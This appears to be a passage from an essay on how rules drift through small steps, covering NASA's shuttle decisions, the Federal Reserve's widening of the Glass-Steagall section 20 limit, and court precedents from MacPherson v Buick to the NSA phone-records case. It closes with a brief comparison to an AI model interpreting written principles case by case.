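The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's work as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. Both actions bring the work closer to an accident. People get daily reminders of cost and workload, but they may not find out where the third boundary is until they cross it. Backup systems make that boundary harder to see, because one layer of protection can weaken without visible effect while another still holds.

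NASA faced each kind of one-way pressure described in the first section. Late in 2002, a long delay would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and made NASA miss the date for a new station module. The request to close the O-ring problem came from a drive to clear reports that had been open for six months or more, which saved people from reviewing them before every flight.

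Nobody can use the model to tell how close an organisation is to an accident, and it is easy to fit to almost any accident afterwards. Vaughan points out that NASA did stop flying to fix clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, so pressure did not override every concern. Cost and schedule had the most influence when the danger was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate it.

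### A knowing gamble, or hindsight?

Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little reassurance about the next. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission as concluding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. A manager who knew was gambling with other people's lives, which is very different from failing to do his job by not knowing.

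There is good evidence that some people knew about the problems. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president in writing that a failure like the one at the nozzle could happen between two segments, with "loss of human life" as the result. In August the vice-president wrote that a leak at any joint would be catastrophic, but the flights continued. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* reports that in 2003, before Columbia broke up, the senior manager Linda Ham wrote in an e-mail that NASA's reasoning for flying with the foam problem was "lousy".

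Vaughan began by looking for misconduct, which by her definition had to involve breaking rules, she explains in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She came to think that people had largely followed NASA's rules and that their decisions made sense to them at the time. Every flight produced anomalies in many parts, and no one could tell which ones mattered until afterwards.

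The argument in the 1978 and 1985 memos predates the accident, so it can't be dismissed as hindsight. But "deliberate gamble" poorly describes how the organisation as a whole behaved. NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a new design if he had known the seal had no reliable backup. Mulloy drew attention to the problem by imposing a formal constraint, which would be odd behaviour for someone trying to hide it. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Managers who believed their own figure did not think they were gambling, but they had the engineers' warnings, so "should have known" is the fairer verdict on most of them.

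### Giving the waivers to someone else

After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers involved and created a central safety office. The Commission had wanted that office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. Vaughan records that each NASA centre instead kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and were funded by the projects they checked. NASA enlarged its safety workforce, then later cut it again.

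The Columbia Board recommended a more radical separation. An independent technical authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements, and it alone would grant waivers to them and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Mulloy could not then have waived his own constraint, and the managers who wanted to launch in 2002 could not have decided that the lost foam was not an anomaly.

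NASA first set up an engineering and safety centre before the Board had published the details, then found that the centre was not what the Board meant. In 2005 it gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists. It soon routed much of this authority through the directors of its centres. NASA still has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, funded separately from the projects they oversee. But centre directors also have missions to support, so the separation is weaker than the one the Board proposed.

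An early test of this authority came in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after Columbia. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam might come off another part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, and they didn't appeal because the crew could shelter in the space station if debris damaged the shuttle. Because of the authority, Griffin had to decide on the whole risk openly, with their objections on record.

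The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about two in three.

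## How a limit on bank affiliates rose from 5 to 25 percent

The Federal Reserve Board, which supervises American bank groups, raised a limit on bank affiliates from 5% of an affiliate's revenue to 25% in under ten years, though the statute's wording did not change. This happened even though the Board published its orders, gave reasons each time and faced opponents who could take it to court. NASA's managers, by contrast, accepted burnt O-rings in internal reviews that few outsiders saw.

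### What Congress feared in 1933

In the 1920s many American banks had affiliates (companies under the same ownership) that underwrote and dealt in securities. Underwriters buy newly issued shares or bonds and resell them to investors, while dealers trade securities on their own account, and both can lose heavily when prices fall. After the crash of 1929, Congress blamed these affiliates for steering bank credit into speculation. *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System*, a 1988 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, lists the dangers that worried legislators. For example, a bank might make unsound loans to prop up its affiliate, or lose the public's confidence when the affiliate lost money.

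The Banking Act of 1933 separated commercial banking from investment banking in provisions known as Glass-Steagall. Section 16 barred banks themselves from underwriting almost anything except government bonds. Section 20 barred them only from affiliating with a company "engaged principally" in the securities business. Senator Carter Glass had wanted a complete separation, and "principally" was the compromise. Congress knew that the word mattered, because it deleted "principally" from another section after Senator Bulkley warned that some large investment houses did so many kinds of business that securities might not be the principal one. Section 20 therefore let affiliates do some underwriting, but Congress did not specify how much.

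### The first 5%

Banks gave up their securities affiliates, and for half a century they had little reason to test the gap. Then Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust asked to underwrite instruments such as mortgage-backed securities and commercial paper (short-term company debt) through subsidiaries that already traded government bonds. In April 1987 the Federal Reserve Board (1987) voted three to two to approve most of what they had requested.

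The majority first decided that government bonds were not "securities" under section 20, since Congress let banks trade them, so only "ineligible" securities, those a bank could not underwrite, would count toward the limit. It then read "engaged principally" to cover any substantial activity and measured this by share of gross revenue. To set the threshold, it looked to the Board's practice under section 32, which stops banks from sharing directors or staff with firms "primarily engaged" in securities. That practice suggested a range of 5% to 10%. The Board chose 5%, described this as a "conservative, step by step approach" and promised a review within a year. It also limited each subsidiary to 5% of the national market in each type of ineligible security.

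The banks had argued that a company's principal activity is its largest, which would have allowed up to 50%. The Board rejected this reading, partly because it would let banks join with the country's largest investment banks, which section 20 was meant to prevent. It also rejected the banks' proposed limits of 10% to 15%, saying that subsidiaries at those levels would be "clearly engaged principally" in securities. The three banks' limits were based partly or wholly on sales and assets, so they can't be compared directly with a revenue limit. But a fourth bank, Security Pacific, asked for a limit of 15% of gross revenue the same spring, and the Board rejected that too.

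Paul Volcker, the Board's chairman, and Governor Wayne Angell dissented. They wanted banks to have these powers but thought the Board could not lawfully grant them. In their view, government bonds were plainly securities, so a subsidiary that traded nothing else was wholly engaged in the securities business. They warned that the majority's reading could let banks affiliate with some of the principal investment houses. Three months earlier, Proxmire (1987), the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had made a similar argument in a letter to Volcker. He too favoured the change but thought only Congress could make it. He pointed out that the Senate had passed a bill in 1984 to allow three of the four activities, and that nobody had suggested then that the Board could already allow them.

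In August 1987 Congress imposed a moratorium that kept approvals of this kind from taking effect until March 1988.

Meanwhile the Securities Industry Association, which represented securities firms, had sued the Board. The Second Circuit did not defer fully to the Board on government bonds, because the Board had ignored its own earlier reading of section 32. But the court studied the history of the Act and reached the same conclusion as the Board. On the revenue limit, the judges found "engaged principally" ambiguous and deferred to the Board, accepting a range of 5% to 10% as reasonable. They said section 20 must at some point set "a hard and fast limit", with no room for adjustment beyond it.

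The court also struck down the market-share limit, because Congress had worried about banks' solvency, not their market share. A bank could make room for more underwriting by moving government-bond business into its subsidiary, which increased the total on which the 5% was calculated. The Board had acknowledged this and pointed to the market-share limit as a restraint that did not depend on the subsidiary's size, but after the ruling only the percentage limit remained.

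### From 5% to 25%

The Board made most of its later changes without touching the percentage.

| Date | What the Board changed | Revenue limit |
|---|---|---|
| April 1987 | Allowed subsidiaries to underwrite a few low-risk kinds of ineligible securities | 5% |
| 1989 | Allowed some of them to underwrite all company bonds and shares | 5% |
| Later in 1989 | Raised the limit | 10% |
| October and November 1989 | Left two lines of business out of the count | 10% |
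| January 1993 | Offered an alternative test adjusted for changes in interest rates | 10% |
| September 1996 | Stopped counting interest on most investment-grade debt as ineligible revenue | 10% |
| December 1996 | Raised the limit and dropped the alternative test | 25% |

The rise to 10% stayed within the range that the Board had announced and the court had upheld. In 1990, a second appeals court approved the extension to company bonds and shares. The exclusions of late 1989, summarised in Heaton's memo *Recent Section 20 Decision by the Federal Reserve* (1989), covered private sales that a subsidiary arranged as an agent and trades it made only to fill a customer's order. The Board reasoned that neither was underwriting or dealing. It made the 1996 change to interest in a separate notice, *10 Percent Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries* (Federal Reserve Board, 1996),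 three months before it raised the limit itself.

The limit was a percentage of a subsidiary's total revenue, which included the revenue from ineligible securities. For every $100 of other revenue, a subsidiary could earn $5.26 from ineligible securities under the 5% limit, $11.11 under the 10% limit and $33.33 under the 25% limit. Raising the limit fivefold therefore let ineligible revenue grow more than sixfold relative to other revenue.

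*Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (Federal Reserve Board, 1996) explains the last rise, from 10% to 25%. Nine years of supervision had persuaded the Board that a subsidiary near the 10% limit was far from being principally engaged in underwriting. The Board also argued that revenue had become a less accurate measure of activity. Company bonds and shares earned higher fees than the securities it had first allowed, so a subsidiary could exceed the limit without doing more underwriting. Competition had also cut brokerage commissions, which counted toward the rest of a subsidiary's revenue, from 0.7–0.9% of the value traded in the early 1980s to below 0.4%.

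These are good reasons to raise the limit, but the Board did not calculate how large an increase they justified. Suppose a firm earned $10 from underwriting ineligible securities and $90 from brokerage, and its commissions then halved. Its ineligible share would rise to about 18%. To reach 25%, it would also have to earn $15 instead of $10 from the same underwriting. Most subsidiaries with the wider powers earned their other revenue from government bonds, not brokerage, so the fall in commissions explains little of their position.

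The argument from higher fees also conflicts with the Board's reasoning in 1987, when it preferred to measure revenue partly because revenue reflected risk. Company bonds and shares brought in more revenue partly because they were riskier, so the measure was working as the Board had intended. The Board replied that these securities earned more even after losses. But the Board had allowed them in 1989, and then used their revenue as a reason to loosen the limit again.

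### Did anyone compare 25% with the statute?

The Federal Reserve Board invited comments, and 34 of the 42 it received favoured the increase. Banks and their trade groups sent 26 of them. One opponent said that any activity amounting to a quarter of a business was by definition "substantial". The Board answered that an activity below 25% was "not per se" a substantial or principal part of a firm's business. This shows that such an activity might be insubstantial, but justifying the limit requires the stronger claim that it always is.

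The Board also compared the new limit with conditions before 1933. It admitted that the data were "sketchy" but believed that many securities firms of the period had earned more than 25% of their revenue from underwriting and dealing, and so would have exceeded the new limit. One leading underwriter, Eastman, Dillon & Co., had earned between 26% and 40% from underwriting in 1943. This was a fixed-reference comparison, and a fairer one than NASA's managers made. But it is weak support for 25% in particular, because the same firms would also have exceeded a 10% limit. The market for government bonds had also been small in the 1920s. A modern firm could do as much underwriting as one of the old affiliates and stay under the limit, because its government-bond revenue made its total revenue so much larger.

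Other opponents repeated the Board's own 1987 argument that a loose limit would let banks join with the largest investment banks. The Board now said this argument restated the market-share test that the court had rejected. It said the relevant comparison was with the affiliates of the 1920s, and doubted that the largest investment banks would meet the 25% limit anyway. Volcker's warning came true while section 20 was still in force. Bankers Trust bought the securities firm Alex. Brown in 1997, and a year later Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned Salomon Smith Barney, one of the largest investment banks in the country.

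The Board also changed one of its reference points. In 1987 it had derived the range for section 20 from its 10% guideline under section 32. In 1996 it raised that guideline to 25%, citing changes in the market and its new limit under section 20. The two figures then matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the increase.

One commenter argued that the Board could not abandon a reading that a court had upheld. The Board cited a recent Supreme Court decision that allowed an agency to change its interpretation if the change was not "sudden and unexplained". That standard protects people from abrupt reversals, but an agency that moves gradually and explains every step can meet it easily. The Court also required the new reading to be a reasonable interpretation of the statute, but judges had ruled only on limits up to 10%.

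### The firewalls and the repeal

In 1987 the Board relied on two protections, a cap on the size of the ineligible business and a set of "firewalls" between the subsidiary and its affiliated bank. For example, the bank could not pass on confidential assessments of a customer's credit without consent, and the subsidiary could not underwrite its affiliates' own securities. In August 1997 the Federal Reserve Board (1997) removed firewalls it found "unduly burdensome or unnecessary in light of other laws" and combined the rest into eight operating standards. It expected the subsidiaries to run more efficiently without a loss of safety. The Board had now loosened both protections within a nine-month period.

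In November 1999, Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which repealed sections 20 and 32 and so removed the percentage limit on bank affiliates. The final votes were 90 to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House. Section 16 remained in force, so banks themselves still could not underwrite most securities.

Economists still dispute whether these changes contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Joseph Stiglitz argued that the repeal brought the risk-taking culture of investment banks into ordinary banking. Citigroup, formed by the 1998 merger, is the best example for his side. It had promised to buy back short-term debt tied to mortgage securities that its investment bank had assembled. In 2007 it had to take on about $25 billion of that debt, which closely resembles the danger Congress identified in 1933.

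Peter Wallison, a former Treasury official, argued that Glass-Steagall would have prevented little of the crisis. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were independent investment banks, and Washington Mutual failed because of home loans, which the Act never restricted. Even under the Act, banks could buy mortgage securities as investments, as the Federal Reserve Board noted in 1987. Wallison's side has the better case on the crisis as a whole. The looser rules probably made Citigroup larger and harder to manage, but its merger took place under the 25% limit, so the repeal alone can't explain those problems.

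### Adaptation by the wrong body

The first section's test for erosion gives a mixed result. The Congress of 1933 would probably have refused the whole change. But in 1935 Glass supported a proposal to let banks underwrite securities again, so his view was less fixed than his speeches suggest.

Later evidence, however, favoured loosening the rule. In 1996 the Board cited several studies of the period before Glass-Steagall. In one of them, the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found that securities underwritten by bank affiliates had performed better than comparable ones from independent investment banks. If Congress had misjudged the danger, relaxing the rule was an adaptation for depositors' purposes.

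But section 20 also reserved that judgement for Congress. The Board accepted this in 1996, when it told banks seeking a still higher limit that it had little authority to set one on the basis of safety, because Congress had already decided which risks were too great. That decision constrained the Board much less once the Board could raise the limit from 5% to 25%. In this respect the rule eroded, as Volcker and Proxmire had said it would, even though they and the Board agreed about the policy. The 1999 vote does not settle the matter, because by then legislators were choosing between approving mergers that had already happened and trying to undo them.

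### After *Loper Bright*

The Second Circuit deferred to the Board under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. An agency could change its reading several times and win every case, as long as each reading was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

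Under the new rule, the Board would probably still have won on government bonds, because the judges reached that conclusion themselves. The percentage would have been harder to defend. *Loper Bright* allows judges to give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has held it consistently. The Board first set its limit 54 years after the Act, then raised it twice. Still, no judge can derive 10% or 25% from the word "principally", so a court with no better figure might have accepted the Board's.

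Two decisions in 2025 show how judges have begun to rule without deferring to agencies. In January the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the Federal Communications Commission's classification of broadband. The agency had reversed that classification several times, and courts had deferred to opposite readings. In March the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treated some kits of gun parts as firearms, so agencies can still win with a new reading. Neither case involved a long series of small steps or can show how many such series agencies now avoid starting.

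Interpretations can still drift after *Loper Bright*. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, and the Supreme Court said its decision did not by itself reopen earlier rulings made under *Chevron*. A reading that had already drifted by 2024 may therefore survive if a court had upheld it. For other ambiguous statutes, judges now decide what the law means, and their readings can also shift between cases.

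## How court precedents changed a liability rule and a surveillance limit

Judges also change rules when no agency is involved, because each decision becomes a precedent that later judges can compare new cases with. Between 1852 and 1916, New York's judges gradually let people sue the maker of a defective product even if they had not bought it directly from the maker. Most lawyers think this improved the law. Starting in 2006, a secret federal court let the US government collect records of nearly every phone call in the country, under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the law had never allowed this.

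### From poison to cars

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only whoever had sold it to him. Lawyers call this requirement of a contract between the two sides privity. The leading case was *Winterbottom v Wright*, an English decision of 1842. A mail-coach driver was injured when his coach broke down, but he lost because he had no contract with the man responsible for maintaining it. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, warned that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and even passers-by.

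New York's highest court made an exception in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852). A dealer had labelled belladonna, a deadly poison, as extract of dandelion and sold it to a druggist, who unknowingly gave it to a patient. The court let the patient recover damages from the dealer because his carelessness had put human life in "imminent danger". The judges said the exception would not cover a person who hired a badly built wagon from a later owner and sued the builder after it overturned.

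Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, traced what happened next in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). He described reasoning from precedent as a process of three steps. A judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule contained in the earlier one, and applies that rule to the later one. The rule seems to come from the earlier case, but the judge can state it only after deciding which similarities matter. The category can therefore change every time someone uses it. (American regulators clear many medical devices by a similar comparison with devices already on sale.)

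The table lists the main New York decisions that Judge Benjamin Cardozo reviewed in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), and ends with *MacPherson* itself.

| Year | Product | Could someone other than the buyer sue? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Mislabelled poison | Yes | The mistake put life in imminent danger |
| 1870 | Balance wheel of a circular saw | No | The buyer knew of the defect, and the wheel lasted five years |
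| 1873 | Steam boiler | No | The buyer had tested it, and the risk was too remote |
| 1882 | Painters' scaffold | Yes | The builder knew that workmen would stand on it |
| 1908 | Bottle of aerated water | Yes | It was likely to explode in ordinary use |
| 1909 | Large coffee urn | Yes, in principle | It was very dangerous unless carefully made |
| 1916 | Car | Yes | A car with a weak wheel was almost certain to injure someone |

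Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer. The defective wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick argued that the exception covered only things made to injure or destroy, such as poisons, explosives and weapons. Cardozo replied that earlier decisions had applied it to a scaffold and a coffee urn, which nobody would describe that way. He conceded that those decisions had perhaps extended the rule of 1852, but wrote, "If so, this court is committed to the extension."

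This makes last-step comparison a duty. Cardozo felt less bound by the decisions that had refused to extend the exception, and said that the boiler case "must be confined to its special facts". If judges treat every extension as binding and every refusal as peculiar to its facts, a category can grow but cannot shrink.

A later court can also overstate what a precedent decided. Seven years after *Statler v. George A. Ray Mfg. Co* (1909), Cardozo wrote that the court in that case had held the maker of the coffee urn liable. The court had actually reversed the judgment that the injured man had won. Judge Hiscock's opinion in *Statler* did accept that a manufacturer could be liable for such an urn, so Cardozo had the principle right but misstated the outcome. Hiscock nevertheless joined Cardozo's opinion.

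Cardozo then restated the rule to treat a thing as dangerous if it is reasonably certain to put "life and limb in peril when negligently made". If the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, he must make it carefully, whether or not he has a contract with them. Buick had read the old exception as covering products that are dangerous when they work properly. Cardozo applied it to products that are dangerous when badly made, which include many ordinary ones. The exception now covered most of the injuries for which the old rule had denied compensation. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) quotes a standard textbook as saying that Cardozo "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases".

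Levi thought legal categories often end this way. Judges build a category by comparing cases, then spend some years sorting new cases into or out of it, until the results have moved so far that its name no longer helps anyone. By 1916 this had happened to the category of "inherently dangerous" things. The trial judge had told MacPherson's jury that a car "is not an inherently dangerous vehicle", and MacPherson still won. Cardozo dismissed the distinction between "inherently" and "imminently" dangerous things as one of several "verbal niceties".

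### Why most lawyers call it adaptation

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, the only dissenter, instead went back to the starting point, the 1852 opinion, and compared the car with its example of a badly built wagon. He argued that at eight miles an hour, the speed MacPherson had been driving, a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a horse-drawn carriage. If the rules for stage coaches did not suit cars, he wrote, the legislature should change them.

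Bartlett was right about how far the rule had moved. The 1852 judges would probably have rejected the whole change, since their own example of a case outside the exception was a badly built wagon. But the exception was meant to protect people from dangers that a careless maker could foresee, and those people were no longer the ones who dealt with the maker. Buick sold its cars to dealers, and Cardozo pointed out that the old rule protected only the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car. A car designed for fifty miles an hour, with seats for three, also put more people at greater risk than a wagon did. By the first section's test, these new circumstances justified the change even if the 1852 judges would have rejected it.

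New York's judges were also the right body to make the decision, because they had created the privity exception themselves and the state's legislature could overrule them. The Federal Reserve Board, by contrast, took over a judgement that Congress had reserved for itself when it loosened the limit on bank affiliates. Bartlett's objection was published, so legislators and other judges could compare it with Cardozo's view. The Second Circuit had ruled for Cadillac in 1915 in a very similar case about a wheel, but it reversed its position after Cardozo's decision.

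Cardozo also set limits. He required the danger to be probable, not merely possible, and left open whether the makers of component parts owed the same duty. Later courts went further, and in most of the United States a bystander hurt by a defective car can now sue its maker. Lord Abinger therefore predicted the direction of the law quite well in 1842, but he was less reliable on the consequences, which he expected to be "absurd and outrageous". Someone who warns of a slippery slope has to be right both that the rule will keep shifting and that the result will be harmful, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

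### What "relevant" came to mean

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after allegations that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans. Its judges usually sit in secret and hear only from the government. At first they approved surveillance of one person, place or account at a time.

Congress did some of the later loosening openly. In 1998 it let the FBI obtain certain business records if specific facts suggested that the person the records concerned was a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, section 215 of the Patriot Act extended this power to "any tangible things". As amended, the section required reasonable grounds to believe that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation", such as one into terrorism. Congress excluded "threat assessments", the early inquiries that FBI agents may begin without any particular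 facts to support them.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had by then begun collecting phone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the government later obtained the court's approval. In 2004 a judge approved the bulk collection of records about internet communications under a provision other than section 215. In May 2006 the government asked to collect phone records under section 215, relying heavily on the judge's 2004 opinion, and the court agreed. It issued detailed rules for handling the records but no opinion explaining why the law allowed their collection.

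The first such opinion on phone records came more than seven years later, in August 2013. Twelve weeks before it, *The Guardian* had published one of the court's orders, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Judge Claire Eagan reasoned that all of the records were relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them and investigators could find those calls only by collecting and searching all the records.

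The court restricted how the NSA could use the phone records. One of 22 designated officials had to have a reasonable suspicion that a number was associated with terrorism before an analyst could search for it. The analyst could then look up the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, a single search would reach about a million numbers. In 2014 President Obama limited searches to the first two of these steps and had judges approve the starting numbers. But these rules governed searches of records the NSA already had, and Congress had used the word "relevant" to limit what the government could collect.

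The oversight board concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme. It found that the government's practice in effect claimed that "essentially all telephone records are relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations". The section also allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records, and the board saw nothing in it that let the government demand new records every day as callers created them. The board found no evidence of bad faith, and no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States.

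In May 2015 three judges of the Second Circuit unanimously ruled against the programme in a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) (The Intercept, 2015). Judge Gerard Lynch, who wrote the opinion in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), agreed with the government that "relevant" was a generous standard. Congress had borrowed it from the rules for grand juries, which can demand large numbers of documents while they look for evidence of a crime.

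The government had precedents for broad demands. One court had upheld a demand for more than two years of money orders over $1,000 from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City. Another had upheld a demand for at least seven years of a doctor's patient files. Lynch asked what had kept these demands within bounds, rather than whether phone records were one step beyond them. He found that each demand was limited by the facts of an investigation or by a period of time. The phone orders had neither limit, and covered even calls that nobody had made yet.

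In 1973 Lynch's court had narrowed a demand for everything in three filing cabinets because it covered papers that nobody had reason to think relevant. He also reasoned that if the government's argument let investigators collect all phone records because a few might later prove useful, it would also let them collect everyone's financial records, medical records and e-mail data. In his view, Congress could not have intended a limit that let them collect anything at all.

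### A large step that looked small

The liability rule's extension from poison to cars over 64 years fits the usual picture of drift, in which many modest steps add up. The surveillance orders fit it less well, because the court moved from individual suspects to almost everyone in one very large step, in 2004, for internet records. Extending that decision to phone records then seemed modest. Each phone order lasted about 90 days, and by early 2015 the court had renewed them 41 times. A judge who compared each renewal with the last would have found almost nothing new apart from changes to the rules on searches.

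The programme is still a better example of erosion than the bank limit was. Congress wanted investigators to have some reason to connect records with a particular investigation before obtaining them, and bulk collection removed that requirement. Congress might well have granted this power if the government had openly asked for it in October 2001. But the people whom the limit protected objected strongly once they found out, and there was little evidence that the programme had made them safer.

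Secrecy kept them from objecting sooner. It also weakened the government's argument in court that Congress had approved the surveillance court's reading by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Legislators who know how judges read a law and renew it unchanged can reasonably be taken to accept that reading. In 2010, however, members of Congress could read about the programme only in a secure room, for a limited time and without their staff. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the briefing paper with other representatives. Lynch concluded that Congress could not have approved a programme that many of its members did not know about. The New York legislature's silence after *MacPherson* is better evidence of consent, because any legislator could read the decision.

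The secret court also had no one whose job was to argue against the government. Its staff lawyers looked for flaws in applications but did not represent the other side. Phone companies could challenge the orders, though Eagan noted in 2013 that none had. Former judges of the court told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that they were comfortable hearing only the government on requests about individuals, but that opposing views would have helped them greatly with requests for new programmes. Opposing views matter more for programmes because a weak argument for one can become the precedent for the next, while a weak application about one suspect mainly affects that suspect.

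Lynch suggested that his court may have reached a different conclusion partly because it had heard both sides. Judge Robert Sack, who agreed with him, wrote separately to show that both sides can take part even when the evidence is secret. He gave the example of the government's attempt in 1971 to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The newspaper's lawyers attended the closed part of the hearing, and Sack described their presence as apparently pivotal.

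However, the trial judge in the ACLU's case accepted the government's reading in 2013 after hearing both sides in open court. Two of the five members of the oversight board also thought the reading defensible after a long investigation. The lack of an opponent therefore doesn't fully explain why judges accepted a broad meaning of "relevant", though together with secrecy it explains why nine years passed before an appeals court examined that meaning.

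Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, although the ACLU notes that the secret court let the programme restart for a 180-day transition. The Act also tells that court to appoint an outside lawyer when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate. The government must review the court's important opinions and publish as much of them as it can. These reforms make it easier for other lawyers to read and challenge the court's precedents, as they can with those of ordinary courts.

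### How one decision makes the next more likely

A slippery slope argument claims that an acceptable decision now will make an unacceptable one more likely later. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), Schauer pointed out that such an argument must explain why people who can tell the acceptable case from the dangerous one today will be unable to do so tomorrow. Vague wording is not a sufficient explanation, because people routinely draw lines between cases that vague words leave unclear. He added that the other side can usually describe a slope of its own. MacPherson's lawyers, for instance, could have warned that if carmakers owed nothing to drivers, food companies would soon owe nothing to anyone who ate at a friend's house.

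In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Volokh described several ways an early decision can lead to a later one. It may make the later one cheaper. For example, a city that has installed cameras to catch speeding drivers needs only new software to track pedestrians. The early decision may also change attitudes, because many people assume that whatever the law already allows is probably reasonable. Finally, it may strengthen the people who want the next step, or make them look too politically successful for politicians to oppose safely.

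Volokh's "small change tolerance" is the mechanism closest to rule drift. People have limited attention and save it for large changes. Anyone who objects strongly to a small one also risks looking petty or extreme, so opponents let it pass and hope to resist something bigger, which never comes. Judges are busy too, so a court of appeal that would reverse a bold new reading may leave a slight extension alone.

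Several of these mechanisms help explain the surveillance case. Once the NSA had a database of phone records, each new use of it would have taken little extra effort, which is why the oversight board warned of "mission creep". The 2004 opinion may also have made bulk collection seem normal to later judges. Small change tolerance explains less, because the 2004 step was not small.

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, fits this case better. It treats a slippery slope as a series of arguments. People accept a reason in order to defend an early decision, and that reason may also justify much more. Predicting where a precedent will lead therefore depends on how far its reasoning reaches as well as how far its result has moved. Eagan's reasoning applied to any large collection with something useful in it. Cardozo's reasoning was also broad, but it included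 conditions that a later manufacturer could argue were not met, such as a probable danger and a lack of further testing.

### Do precedents settle?

Some economists have argued that rules made by judges should improve over time. In one version of this theory, people keep challenging bad rules, which cause costly disputes, until judges replace them, while good rules survive because they cause fewer disputes. If so, a rule may change for a while but should eventually become stable, with later small changes correcting earlier mistakes.

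Niblett, Posner and Shleifer tested part of this theory in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010). They studied the economic loss rule, which concerns the same boundary between contract and negligence as *MacPherson*. If a builder uses bad concrete and a wall falls on a visitor, the visitor can sue for negligence. If the wall only cracks and the owner has to pay for repairs, the rule generally limits the owner to whatever his contract provides. They collected 461 state appeals court decisions in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005 and checked whether judges applied the rule or found an exception.

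The law developed differently in different states and had not settled by the end of the 35 years. Judges' decisions varied with the kinds of claim plaintiffs made, the relative economic power of the two sides, and federal decisions that state judges had no duty to follow.

This is a serious problem for the view that a line of precedents will reach the right answer if left alone. It is weaker evidence that precedents erode rules, because a rule that fails to settle may be moving back and forth rather than weakening. The study also covers only one rule in one industry. And people seldom pay for an appeal when they already know how it will be decided, so appeal decisions overrepresent the points still in dispute, and the economic loss rule may have been more settled among builders than those decisions suggest.

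### Precedent against text

David Strauss, a constitutional scholar at the University of Chicago, defends incremental change even for the US Constitution. In *Common Law Constitutional Interpretation* (1996) and *The Living Constitution* (2010), he argues that judges decide most constitutional cases by building on precedent and rarely by studying the text. He thinks this is the right approach because a judge who extends earlier decisions can draw on other judges' experience, and is less likely to make a large mistake than one who relies on a grand theory.

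Strauss's best example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in state schools. The Supreme Court had allowed "separate but equal" facilities since 1896. From 1938 onwards, it found in case after case that the separate arrangements for black graduate and law students were not equal. By 1954 those decisions had left little of the doctrine, and the Court openly rejected it for schools. Each decision had both weakened the rule and added evidence against the claim that separate facilities could be equal.

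In *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that judges could develop their own rules by analogy, as Cardozo had done, but he objected to their treating a statute or the Constitution the same way. Legislators vote on particular words, and if judges can shift the meaning of those words a little in each case, voters end up with a law that nobody they elected ever approved. On this view, a judge should compare each new reading with the enacted text, however many precedents lie in between. The same choice arises when an AI model applies written principles case by case, because each new reading can be compared with the original text or with earlier readings.

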